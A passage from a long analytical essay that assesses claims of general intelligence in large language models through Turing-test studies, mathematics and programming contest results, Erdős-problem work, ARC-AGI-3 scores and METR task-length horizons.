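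GPT-4.5 met Turing's forecast by a wide margin, though about 25 years late. It also met the forecast without the persona, since judges in that condition were right about 65 percent of the time, below the 70 percent Turing predicted as the maximum.

The criterion is harder to apply because Jones and Bergen did not run the game between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 such games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, along with 37 games using GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Judges had no time limit. They misidentified the man and the woman in 21 games, or 57 percent, so a machine would need to mislead them about as often to meet the criterion, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge out of 37.

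Temtsin and colleagues' result is the strongest against a pass, but they tested an old model, GPT-4-Turbo, with a prompt that probably hurt its performance. They told it to use formal language, write at most two sentences per answer, and make frequent grammatical errors. In the San Diego study, judges decided largely on style, and GPT-4o also did badly without a persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other LLMs, which now looks unlikely. They also suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data.

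### Longer and harder tests

To test the effect of time, Jones and Bergen ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 people from Prolific. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 percent of games, LLaMa in 56 percent and ELIZA in 17 percent.

The fall from 73 to 59 percent doesn't prove that longer conversations make a machine easier to identify, because the model also changed. LLaMa gives a cleaner comparison, since it used the same persona and faced people from the same website in both tests. It won 65 percent of its games at five minutes and 56 percent at fifteen. That gap could be chance in samples of about 150 games, but ELIZA's rate on Prolific also fell, from 27 to 17 percent, so extra time probably helps judges a little. Judges still couldn't reliably pick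 out GPT-5. Its 59 percent is also close to the 57 percent error rate in Temtsin and colleagues' game between a man and a woman, although the players and conditions were quite different.

Segersven and Henttonen set no time limit, and their games took between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Despite the length of the games, judges asked only about five questions on average, and everyone acted as judge and respondent at the same time. With so few judges, their true accuracy could have been as high as two in three.

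Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by building a system to imitate a specific person, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that can't be distinguished from guessing. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which an LLM knew the slang and facts of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

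Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert judges to future work. A proposal in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) is to hold a first round to find the best human judges, then test the machines against them. This would depart from Turing's rules, since he said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines. It would still be worth doing, because skilled judges are more likely to discover what a model can't do.

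### Are the judges just gullible?

People have overestimated chatbots since the 1960s. ELIZA's replies were predictable enough to reveal that it was a program, but some users believed it was analysing them and asked to be alone with it, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in the three-party game, but none ever won it.

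In 2014, the organisers of another event announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. They used Turing's forecast as the pass mark, which meant fooling three judges in ten. Goostman also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led judges to forgive its strange answers. The first large test of LLMs was "Human or Not?", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with one partner. Players who met a bot recognised it 60 percent of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, 2024) then reported that judges with a single partner took GPT-4 for a human in 54 percent of five-minute games.

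Given this history, many researchers distrust any claimed pass. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the test "a test of human gullibility" and doubts that GPT-4.5 could fool a trained judge for hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that short games with ordinary judges are a very simple version of what Turing proposed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise the same objection against the *Nature* commentary, citing Goostman.

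Marcus also remarks that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when the model had no persona. ELIZA's margin over GPT-4o was under two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, but it's still embarrassing that a program from the 1960s did about as well. Jones and Bergen found from judges' written comments that some had taken ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. These judges reasoned wrongly about how an AI would behave, which is different from believing whatever a program tells them.

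The three-party format addresses part of the objection. A judge who talks to only one partner may give an evasive program the benefit of the doubt, but here the judge can compare the program with a real person, and it has to seem more human than that person. Jones and Bergen infer that a model can lose because of superficial faults but needs more than superficial tricks to win.

That inference seems too strong. If judges look for slang and missing commas, a program that writes that way can beat a person who writes correctly. Something similar happened in Finland, where judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments and were right in only 2. Also, nobody had coached the human participants in San Diego to seem human, and Jones and Bergen concede that these participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

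Later work shows that the conversations contained clues that the original judges missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones, gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, picked the human in 89 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent for the original judges. But GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in the words, so it did much worse when the machine was ELIZA. It picked the human in only 59 percent of those pairs, while two of the LLMs tested recognised ELIZA every time. GPTZero detects the style of an LLM, and a distinctive style is not a sign of poor understanding.

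Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a similar pattern outside conversation. More than 3,800 people each read a short story involving, for example, a lie or a misunderstanding, then two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. The researchers used only correct answers, so the judges could not identify the model by its mistakes about the story. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typos could distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones 93 percent of the time. People did only modestly better than chance. Many still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but did not help with GPT-5's.

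These judges were looking for differences between the human and the AI, so "gullible" is not quite the right word for them. They often looked in the wrong places, relying on ideas about AI that newer models had made outdated.

### What the result supports

GPT-4.5 had the same network and knowledge with the persona as without it. A few lines about slang and shyness can't have doubled its intelligence, so the win rate must depend heavily on something other than intelligence. The tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o also suggests this, because GPT-4o can explain a poem or write a working program and ELIZA can't. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass it.

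This makes 73 percent a poor measure of general intelligence, but the commentary's criteria at this level are only basic literacy and adequate conversation. GPT-4.5's performance is good evidence of both. With the persona, it stayed in character while strangers chose the subjects, looked for slips and compared it with a real person. ELIZA's 23 percent shows roughly how well simple rules and stock replies can do in the same test. GPT-4.5's losses without the persona don't show that it conversed badly, since seeming to know too much can also lead judges to identify a machine.

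Eight short messages can't show whether a model has depth in mathematics or science, could learn a job, or would remember the judge the next day. A longer conversation could test some of this, but it wouldn't settle whether behaviour can ever be enough to establish intelligence. A future failure would also be weak evidence of lower ability by itself, because people might learn to recognise the next generation of models by their punctuation even if those models were no less capable.

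## Do Olympiad medals and results across many fields prove general intelligence?

Eight short messages leave little room to show depth, so the four authors turn to evidence at their expert level. The best-known example is a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three, and must write a full proof for each problem. A perfect proof earns seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

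### The 2025 medals

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, for 35 points. That was the lowest score that earned gold, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), and 26 of the 630 students scored higher. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports 67 gold medallists, so 41 students tied with the models.

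OpenAI's model had no internet access or mathematical software, and three former IMO medallists marked its proofs for the company. DeepMind had IMO coordinators mark the solutions from its model, Gemini Deep Think, by the criteria they use for students. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) says that DeepMind had trained this version on extra proofs, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and added general hints to its instructions. Human contestants also practise on old problems and get hints from coaches, so this help doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned in AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had intervened.

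In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages for these systems, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, a language model read the same problem sheet as the students and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. This change in method is better evidence of generality than the improvement from silver to gold.

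The problems were also easier than the medal suggests. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team. On this scale, the five problems the models solved rate between 5 and 25, and the sixth rates 50. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest that spring. Epoch AI therefore thought the models had mainly become more reliable, since each had only one chance to submit and produced five proofs without logical gaps. Some of the proofs were also strangely laborious. The first problem, the easiest for people, depends on a single observation about the sides of a triangle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach it.

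The public could not try either model at the time, although DeepMind planned to give a version of its own to selected testers, including mathematicians. In *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests AI on newly released contests, publicly available models scored below 40 percent on the same six problems. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that GPT-5 did not have the new capabilities.

### A programming contest and two perfect scores

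At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams write programs, and only a fully correct program earns points. In September 2025, the 139 finalist teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11, and OpenAI's system solved all 12. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an official judge evaluated the submissions alongside the human entries.

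Gemini solved ten problems, including one that no university team solved. The task was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as fast as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anything in between, so a program can't try every setting. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, worked out the best duct settings for any given set of priorities, and then used a theorem from game theory to search for the priorities that constrained the flow most. Each technique was standard, but none of the teams found the combination.

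Perfect scores at the IMO followed in July 2026. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems. Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia. But Zhong (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT168, describes Huawei's entrant as an agent built for the contest, with tools for algebra and drawing figures, rather than a general-purpose model.

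| Contest | System | Solved | Conditions | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 5 of 6 | No tools or internet | Three former medallists |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 5 of 6 | Sample solutions and hints | IMO coordinators |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, several models | 12 of 12 | Could run code, no internet | Official ICPC judge |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 | Several agents, could run code | ICPC |
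| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 6 of 6 | No human intervention | IMO organisers |

Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks in 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. AFP also reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored the full 42 points. A result that had needed a secret experimental model a year earlier had become fairly routine.

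### Parrots, interpolation and extrapolation

People who call LLMs "stochastic parrots" can accept all these scores. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and on this view a model only picks words that are likely to follow one another. The crudest version, in which the model repeats solutions it has memorised, is wrong because the contest problems were new. A better version is that contest problems can be solved with a familiar stock of methods, which a network trained on thousands of worked solutions can combine without understanding them. Epoch AI's description of the 2025 problems lends this some support, since several of them could be solved with the obvious approach.

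Critics often make this point with two terms from statistics, interpolation (estimating a value between known examples) and extrapolation (going beyond them). One contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports believes that LLMs only interpolate, but that most of what people do, even in science, is also interpolation. Another thinks an LLM could write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, because it has been trained on examples of both, but sees no reason to expect an original proof or another "Eleanor Rigby" from it.

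The distinction is clear when there is only one quantity. If a program has learned house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres, a home of 120 square metres calls for interpolation and one of 400 for extrapolation. With many quantities, a new case has to lie within the region that the known examples span in every direction at once. Suppose that there are 1,000 independent quantities, and that a new case has a 99 percent chance of falling within the known range on each. Its chance of falling within the range on all of them is

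$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. An LLM represents text with thousands of numbers, so on this strict definition almost every new input requires extrapolation, including a dull one. A third contributor at Leiter Reports makes this argument, citing work by Yann LeCun and others.

The claim that LLMs only interpolate is false under the strict meaning of extrapolation. A critic could use the word more loosely, to mean succeeding at something unlike the training text. That version of the claim is very hard to test, because the training text includes a large part of the internet and nobody can describe its contents precisely enough to say what is unlike it.

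The same contributor thinks it is more useful to look for the procedures a network has learned. Researchers at Anthropic found parts of LLMs, called induction heads, that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. This works even for an invented name that appears in no training text, so the network has learned a rule and not just a phrase. Copying is a modest skill, though, and the contributor acknowledges that there is mixed evidence on whether LLMs build systematic models of the world.

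### The Erdős problems

Unsolved problems are a better test of originality than contests if nobody has written a solution for the model to absorb, but some problems listed as open already have published solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 of the conjectures left by Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century. "Open" on this list means roughly that at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report that GPT-5 helped them find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

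Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) carried out the most careful early study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In one week of December 2025, they ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's built-in proof checker narrowed the answers to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians then discarded the clear failures, and specialists examined the remaining 27 in detail.

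The team reached a firm verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. Of these, 137 (68.5 percent) had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were valid proofs, but Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way that Erdős can't have meant, often one that made it trivial. The remaining 13 (6.5 percent) dealt with the intended problem.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known solution | 2 |
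| Partial solution | Found the first known solution to one part | 2 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution that turned out to exist already | 4 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 5 |

So Aletheia produced something apparently new on four of 700 problems, a figure Feng and colleagues call an upper limit. They had earlier counted nine new solutions, but the number fell with each further search of the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives an intermediate count of five. One of the rediscovered solutions was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős problem. Another problem closely resembled an exercise from a Chinese Olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues found no sign of direct copying in Aletheia's working, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model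 reproduces a proof from its training text without identifying the source.

They also judge that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They single out the solution to problem 1051 as slightly non-trivial, and it led to a paper written with human mathematicians. But of the five people who marked the original proof, four accepted a step described as standard and one thought it too loose.

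Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited results of this kind against the commentary. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they argued that the models were quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also describes the solutions of January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. This reading is fair, and Feng and colleagues largely shared it, but it weakens the commentary less than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suggest. Most professional mathematicians work by recombining known techniques, and we don't doubt their intelligence because of it. The commentary's expert level requires competence, and only the level above it requires a new kind of mathematics.

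### What happened next

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart for a given number of points in a plane. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and mentions a shorter version of the argument that people have verified. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) took the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

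A controlled test gave more modest results. In the second round of First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, four AI systems attempted ten research problems that were not in any training data, and anonymous specialists marked the answers. The systems did not match top mathematicians, according to *Nature*'s news report. The best one, a ChatGPT model that could consult a "council" of other LLMs when stuck, got six or seven right, according to *Scientific American*. Still, hardly anyone could solve six of these research problems across several branches of mathematics.

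Results on famous problems followed. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) cites a post of 20 July in which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture held that a system of polynomials that turns one list of numbers into another can be reversed by other polynomials if a certain test from calculus gives the same nonzero result at every point. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an article on how this short post had mathematicians rethinking AI. In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had helped it solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that OpenAI's announcement set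 off a dispute about credit.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Harrison Dupré puts its length at more than 250,000 pages. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, in effect sets the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge supplied the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that it is correct.

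These results overturn part of the critics' case. The Riemann hypothesis didn't stay unproved until 2026 because it was obscure, and the contributor at Leiter Reports who saw no reason to expect original proofs was shown to be wrong within months. Someone could still argue that the models recombine known techniques on a vast scale, but if recombination is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is no longer evidence that the models lack ability.

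However, the results don't show that the commentary was right in February, because its claim was about the models of that time, which had solved a few minor Erdős problems. Stronger models with the same basic design show that this design could achieve more than many critics thought, but they don't show how intelligent the earlier models were.

### Have they reached the superhuman level?

The highest level of the commentary's cascade requires an AI to make revolutionary discoveries and consistently outperform leading experts across a range of domains. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a strong candidate for a revolutionary discovery. One could object that a scientific revolution usually brings a new way of thinking, as relativity did, and that a proof of something most mathematicians already believed may not. It will take time to learn whether the quarter of a million pages contain ideas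 that people can use elsewhere.

Consistency is harder to measure because companies announce successes and seldom list failures. In the summer of 2026, a writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI's model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures the company tried, and noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of open problems. OpenAI's Noam Brown had also mentioned failed attempts at the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Those figures are out of date, and a low success rate is normal in research, since no mathematician solves more than a tiny fraction of the famous problems.

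The superhuman level must be shown "across a range of domains." These results all come from mathematics, so the level as a whole remains unproven.

### From mathematics to other abilities

A medal alone can't prove general intelligence. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal standard in 2024 but couldn't hold an everyday conversation. The argument also needs a reason to think that ability in mathematics goes with ability in other fields. The two often go together in people, but they may not in systems that learn mathematics from millions of automatically marked attempts.

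The practice stage of an LLM's training depends on answers that can be checked. After training, the model can also make many attempts and keep the one that passes. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model, told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, whereas readers of a poem will disagree. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A lot of programming and engineering can be tested this way, but less of teaching, diplomacy or fiction.

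The boundary between tasks a program can mark and tasks that need judgment is not sharp. Wei and Hsu chose written proofs because no simple program could mark them at the time, and they say their methods were general. Willison quotes Wei as saying the medal did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Success with written proofs is some evidence that training can work where judgment is needed, though mathematicians have much firmer standards for a proof than critics have for a novel.

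Evidence from writing and the humanities is thin and mostly anecdotal. On Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, one scholar described trying to get ChatGPT to anticipate the ideas in a project on philosophy and poetry. It wrote competent but generic essays that never included those ideas. A fiction writer thought AI was useful as an editor but couldn't react to a story as a reader does, though its comparison of Stoicism with existentialism impressed an authority on Stoicism. Leiter reports that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges leave their real reasons, such as views on social policy, out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the text LLMs learn from. Another contributor replied that this would make LLMs ignorant, not unintelligent. That seems right, since a clever student who had only those opinions to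 read would make the same mistake.

Models do well in natural science examinations, and GPT-5 got full marks for science in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, but making discoveries is different from passing examinations. Lin and Cheng write that designing drugs or microchips takes the same skills as the programming contest, but contest problems are stated exactly and answers can be marked in seconds. A new drug may take years to test, and a laboratory can't run a million trials and reward the best one.

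Human guidance also complicates the evidence. In the statement Harrison Dupré quotes, Alpöge describes discovering the Riemann proof while "working with Claude", which leaves open how much of the reasoning was Alpöge's. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* declined to count another problem as solved by AI, and one of the mathematicians involved thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the machine's. Doctoral students also get their problems and much of their direction from a supervisor, so guidance weakens the commentary's claim less than it may seem to, unless general intelligence includes choosing what to work on.

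The commentary's standard is an individual person, which raises a question about results from large teams of agents. Several Gemini agents worked together at the ICPC, and a company could run far more. A thousand agents working on a problem for a month would put in about 83 years of work. We shouldn't credit a single agent with all of that, just as we don't credit each employee with everything a company can do. One contributor at Leiter Reports compares praising AI for feats that take huge memory and computing power to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. The comparison is too harsh, because the agents have to choose promising ideas and build on one another's work. But a fair comparison with a person would use what one agent can do in a reasonable time, and the Olympiad comes closer to that.

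Combining results from several models raises a similar problem, because general intelligence is supposed to belong to one system. GPT-4.5 won the Turing-test games, an unreleased model won gold at the Olympiad, and two models shared the work at the ICPC. These results don't show that any one model can do all three. GPT-5's results partly answer this objection, since it solved 11 of the ICPC problems and also received full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and colleagues. By July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic could solve the entire Olympiad paper. If the same model can also explain a lease, translate a letter and plan a journey, those abilities are better evidence of its breadth than another mathematics medal would be.

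## Do the models cope with unfamiliar and long tasks as people do?

Contests and examinations have clear questions, short time limits and answers that someone can mark. In a letter to *Nature* and a longer essay, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus responded to the commentary by arguing that success on such tasks doesn't amount to general intelligence. They also released the essay as a preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. They think current models lack flexibility, reliability and transfer (the ability to apply what is learned in one kind of task to another).

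They give two reasons for distrusting benchmark scores. A benchmark tests a narrow skill without the context that makes real work difficult. Developers also train models on the benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them, so a model can do well on the test and badly in a slightly different situation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical research in which models still gave accurate answers when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. The accurate answers are as worrying as the unstable ones, because a model that answers correctly without the key information must be relying on something else.

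Their essay also describes current systems as poor at long chains of reasoning, sensitive to the wording of a request, and dependent on people to set the task, judge the result and correct it. The Nature commentary can't dismiss these criticisms as bias in favour of humans, since we would also think less of a person who could do only what they had rehearsed.

### A study of news judgements

The reply's main evidence about judgement is a 2025 study by Quattrociocchi, Loru and other colleagues, in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria. The difference mattered most for politically charged or controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, explaining that nobody had corroborated the claims or that a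 mistake could have serious consequences. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the material they were given described the evidence as uncertain. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term "epistemia" for this production of plausible text in place of weighing evidence.

Under the commentary's definition, models can reach the same verdict as people by a different route, but ignoring uncertainty counts against them because it makes the verdict worse. However, the essay gives no figures for the size of the difference, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and plenty of people are also too sure of themselves about politics. The study supports a complaint about those models' judgement much better than a general conclusion about what LLMs lack.

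### Hallucination and uneven ability

Misplaced confidence is also why hallucination is such a problem. The commentary's reply is that people misremember too, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Two sisters can remember the same holiday differently and both be certain. So the reply defeats the simple argument that a system can't be intelligent if it confidently states falsehoods.

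It works less well against an objection about the kind of mistakes LLMs make. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes their errors as bizarre and unpredictable. A model may summarise a real book accurately and then summarise a non-existent one with equal confidence. "Jagged intelligence" means being superhuman at some tasks but failing at others that a person would find similar or easier. In one of Mitchell's examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are slightly small. The total is 190, since size doesn't affect the count. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like this made several models do much worse.

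Human errors are easier to predict because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain a mathematical proof can almost certainly add up a shopping bill, so an employer doesn't check. Mitchell points out that this inference is unsafe for LLMs. It is also unsafe to judge LLMs by tests designed for people, such as bar examinations, because the designers assumed that candidates would not have memorised a large part of the internet.

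This is a serious problem for the commentary's third step, that evidence good enough for a person is good enough for a machine. Requiring more evidence from a model than from a person is a reasonable response to a known difference between them, and needn't come from bias. Mitchell agrees with the commentary that LLMs are an alien form of intelligence, but said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring it, and would borrow some from psychologists who study babies and animals. Testing models directly on easy tasks as well as hard ones could answer the objection, provided that failures are counted along with successes.

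Some of Mitchell's examples involve older models, and simple mistakes have become a weaker argument since. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Anthropic's November model no longer consist of "simple errors or hallucinations", but calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one experienced user's impression and doesn't measure how often the model states falsehoods, but it suggests that critics should now look for weaknesses in more complicated work.

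### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the set of interactive games on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, directly tests how well a system handles something new. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored only 0.18 percent in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models were tested after the commentary appeared and still scored this low, so the critics had good grounds in February for saying that LLMs coped badly with unfamiliar tasks.

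In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) explains that this software, called a harness, controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers between requests. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The second harness preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

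| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra could keep its reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference. This suggests most of its losses with the standard harness came from forgetting what it had already worked out, not from being unable to work it out. The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role, since ARC Prize describes it as preserving the model's own reasoning, not supplying solutions.

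The higher score is the better one to compare with people's, because human players remember why they made their last move and would do much worse if they had to rely on a notepad. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. That requirement is fair if knowing what to write down is part of intelligence, but the human players did not have to meet it.

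ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up. With its reasoning kept and effort at the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it eventually solved a game.

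In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the order of its next moves. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added parts for combat and moving patrols, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game. This is hard to describe as repeating familiar answers, though someone can still call it statistical approximation.

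ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The action count also leaves out everything a model learned before the test, and the results don't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores depend on heavily optimised prompts. Even so, the general complaint that LLMs can't handle unfamiliar problems no longer holds. A narrower complaint remains about unfamiliar problems that have no fixed rules or definite goal.

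### How long a task can a model complete?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also said that LLMs struggle with long tasks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

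$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $P(t)$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50 percent horizon. When $t = h$, the fraction is one half.
- $\beta$ (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR added this Anthropic model to its chart on 20 February 2026, it first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. These figures give a $\beta$ of about 0.53, so the curve predicts that the model would complete a four-hour task about 66 percent of the time. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). The critics' complaint in February was therefore wrong if a 50 percent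 chance of finishing a day's work is enough, but reasonable if we expect an 80 percent chance.

Horizons have grown quickly since. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with tasks that would take people far longer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a conversion from general benchmark scores to METR's scale to estimate that the leading models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours by 1 September. Their 50 percent horizon must be longer.

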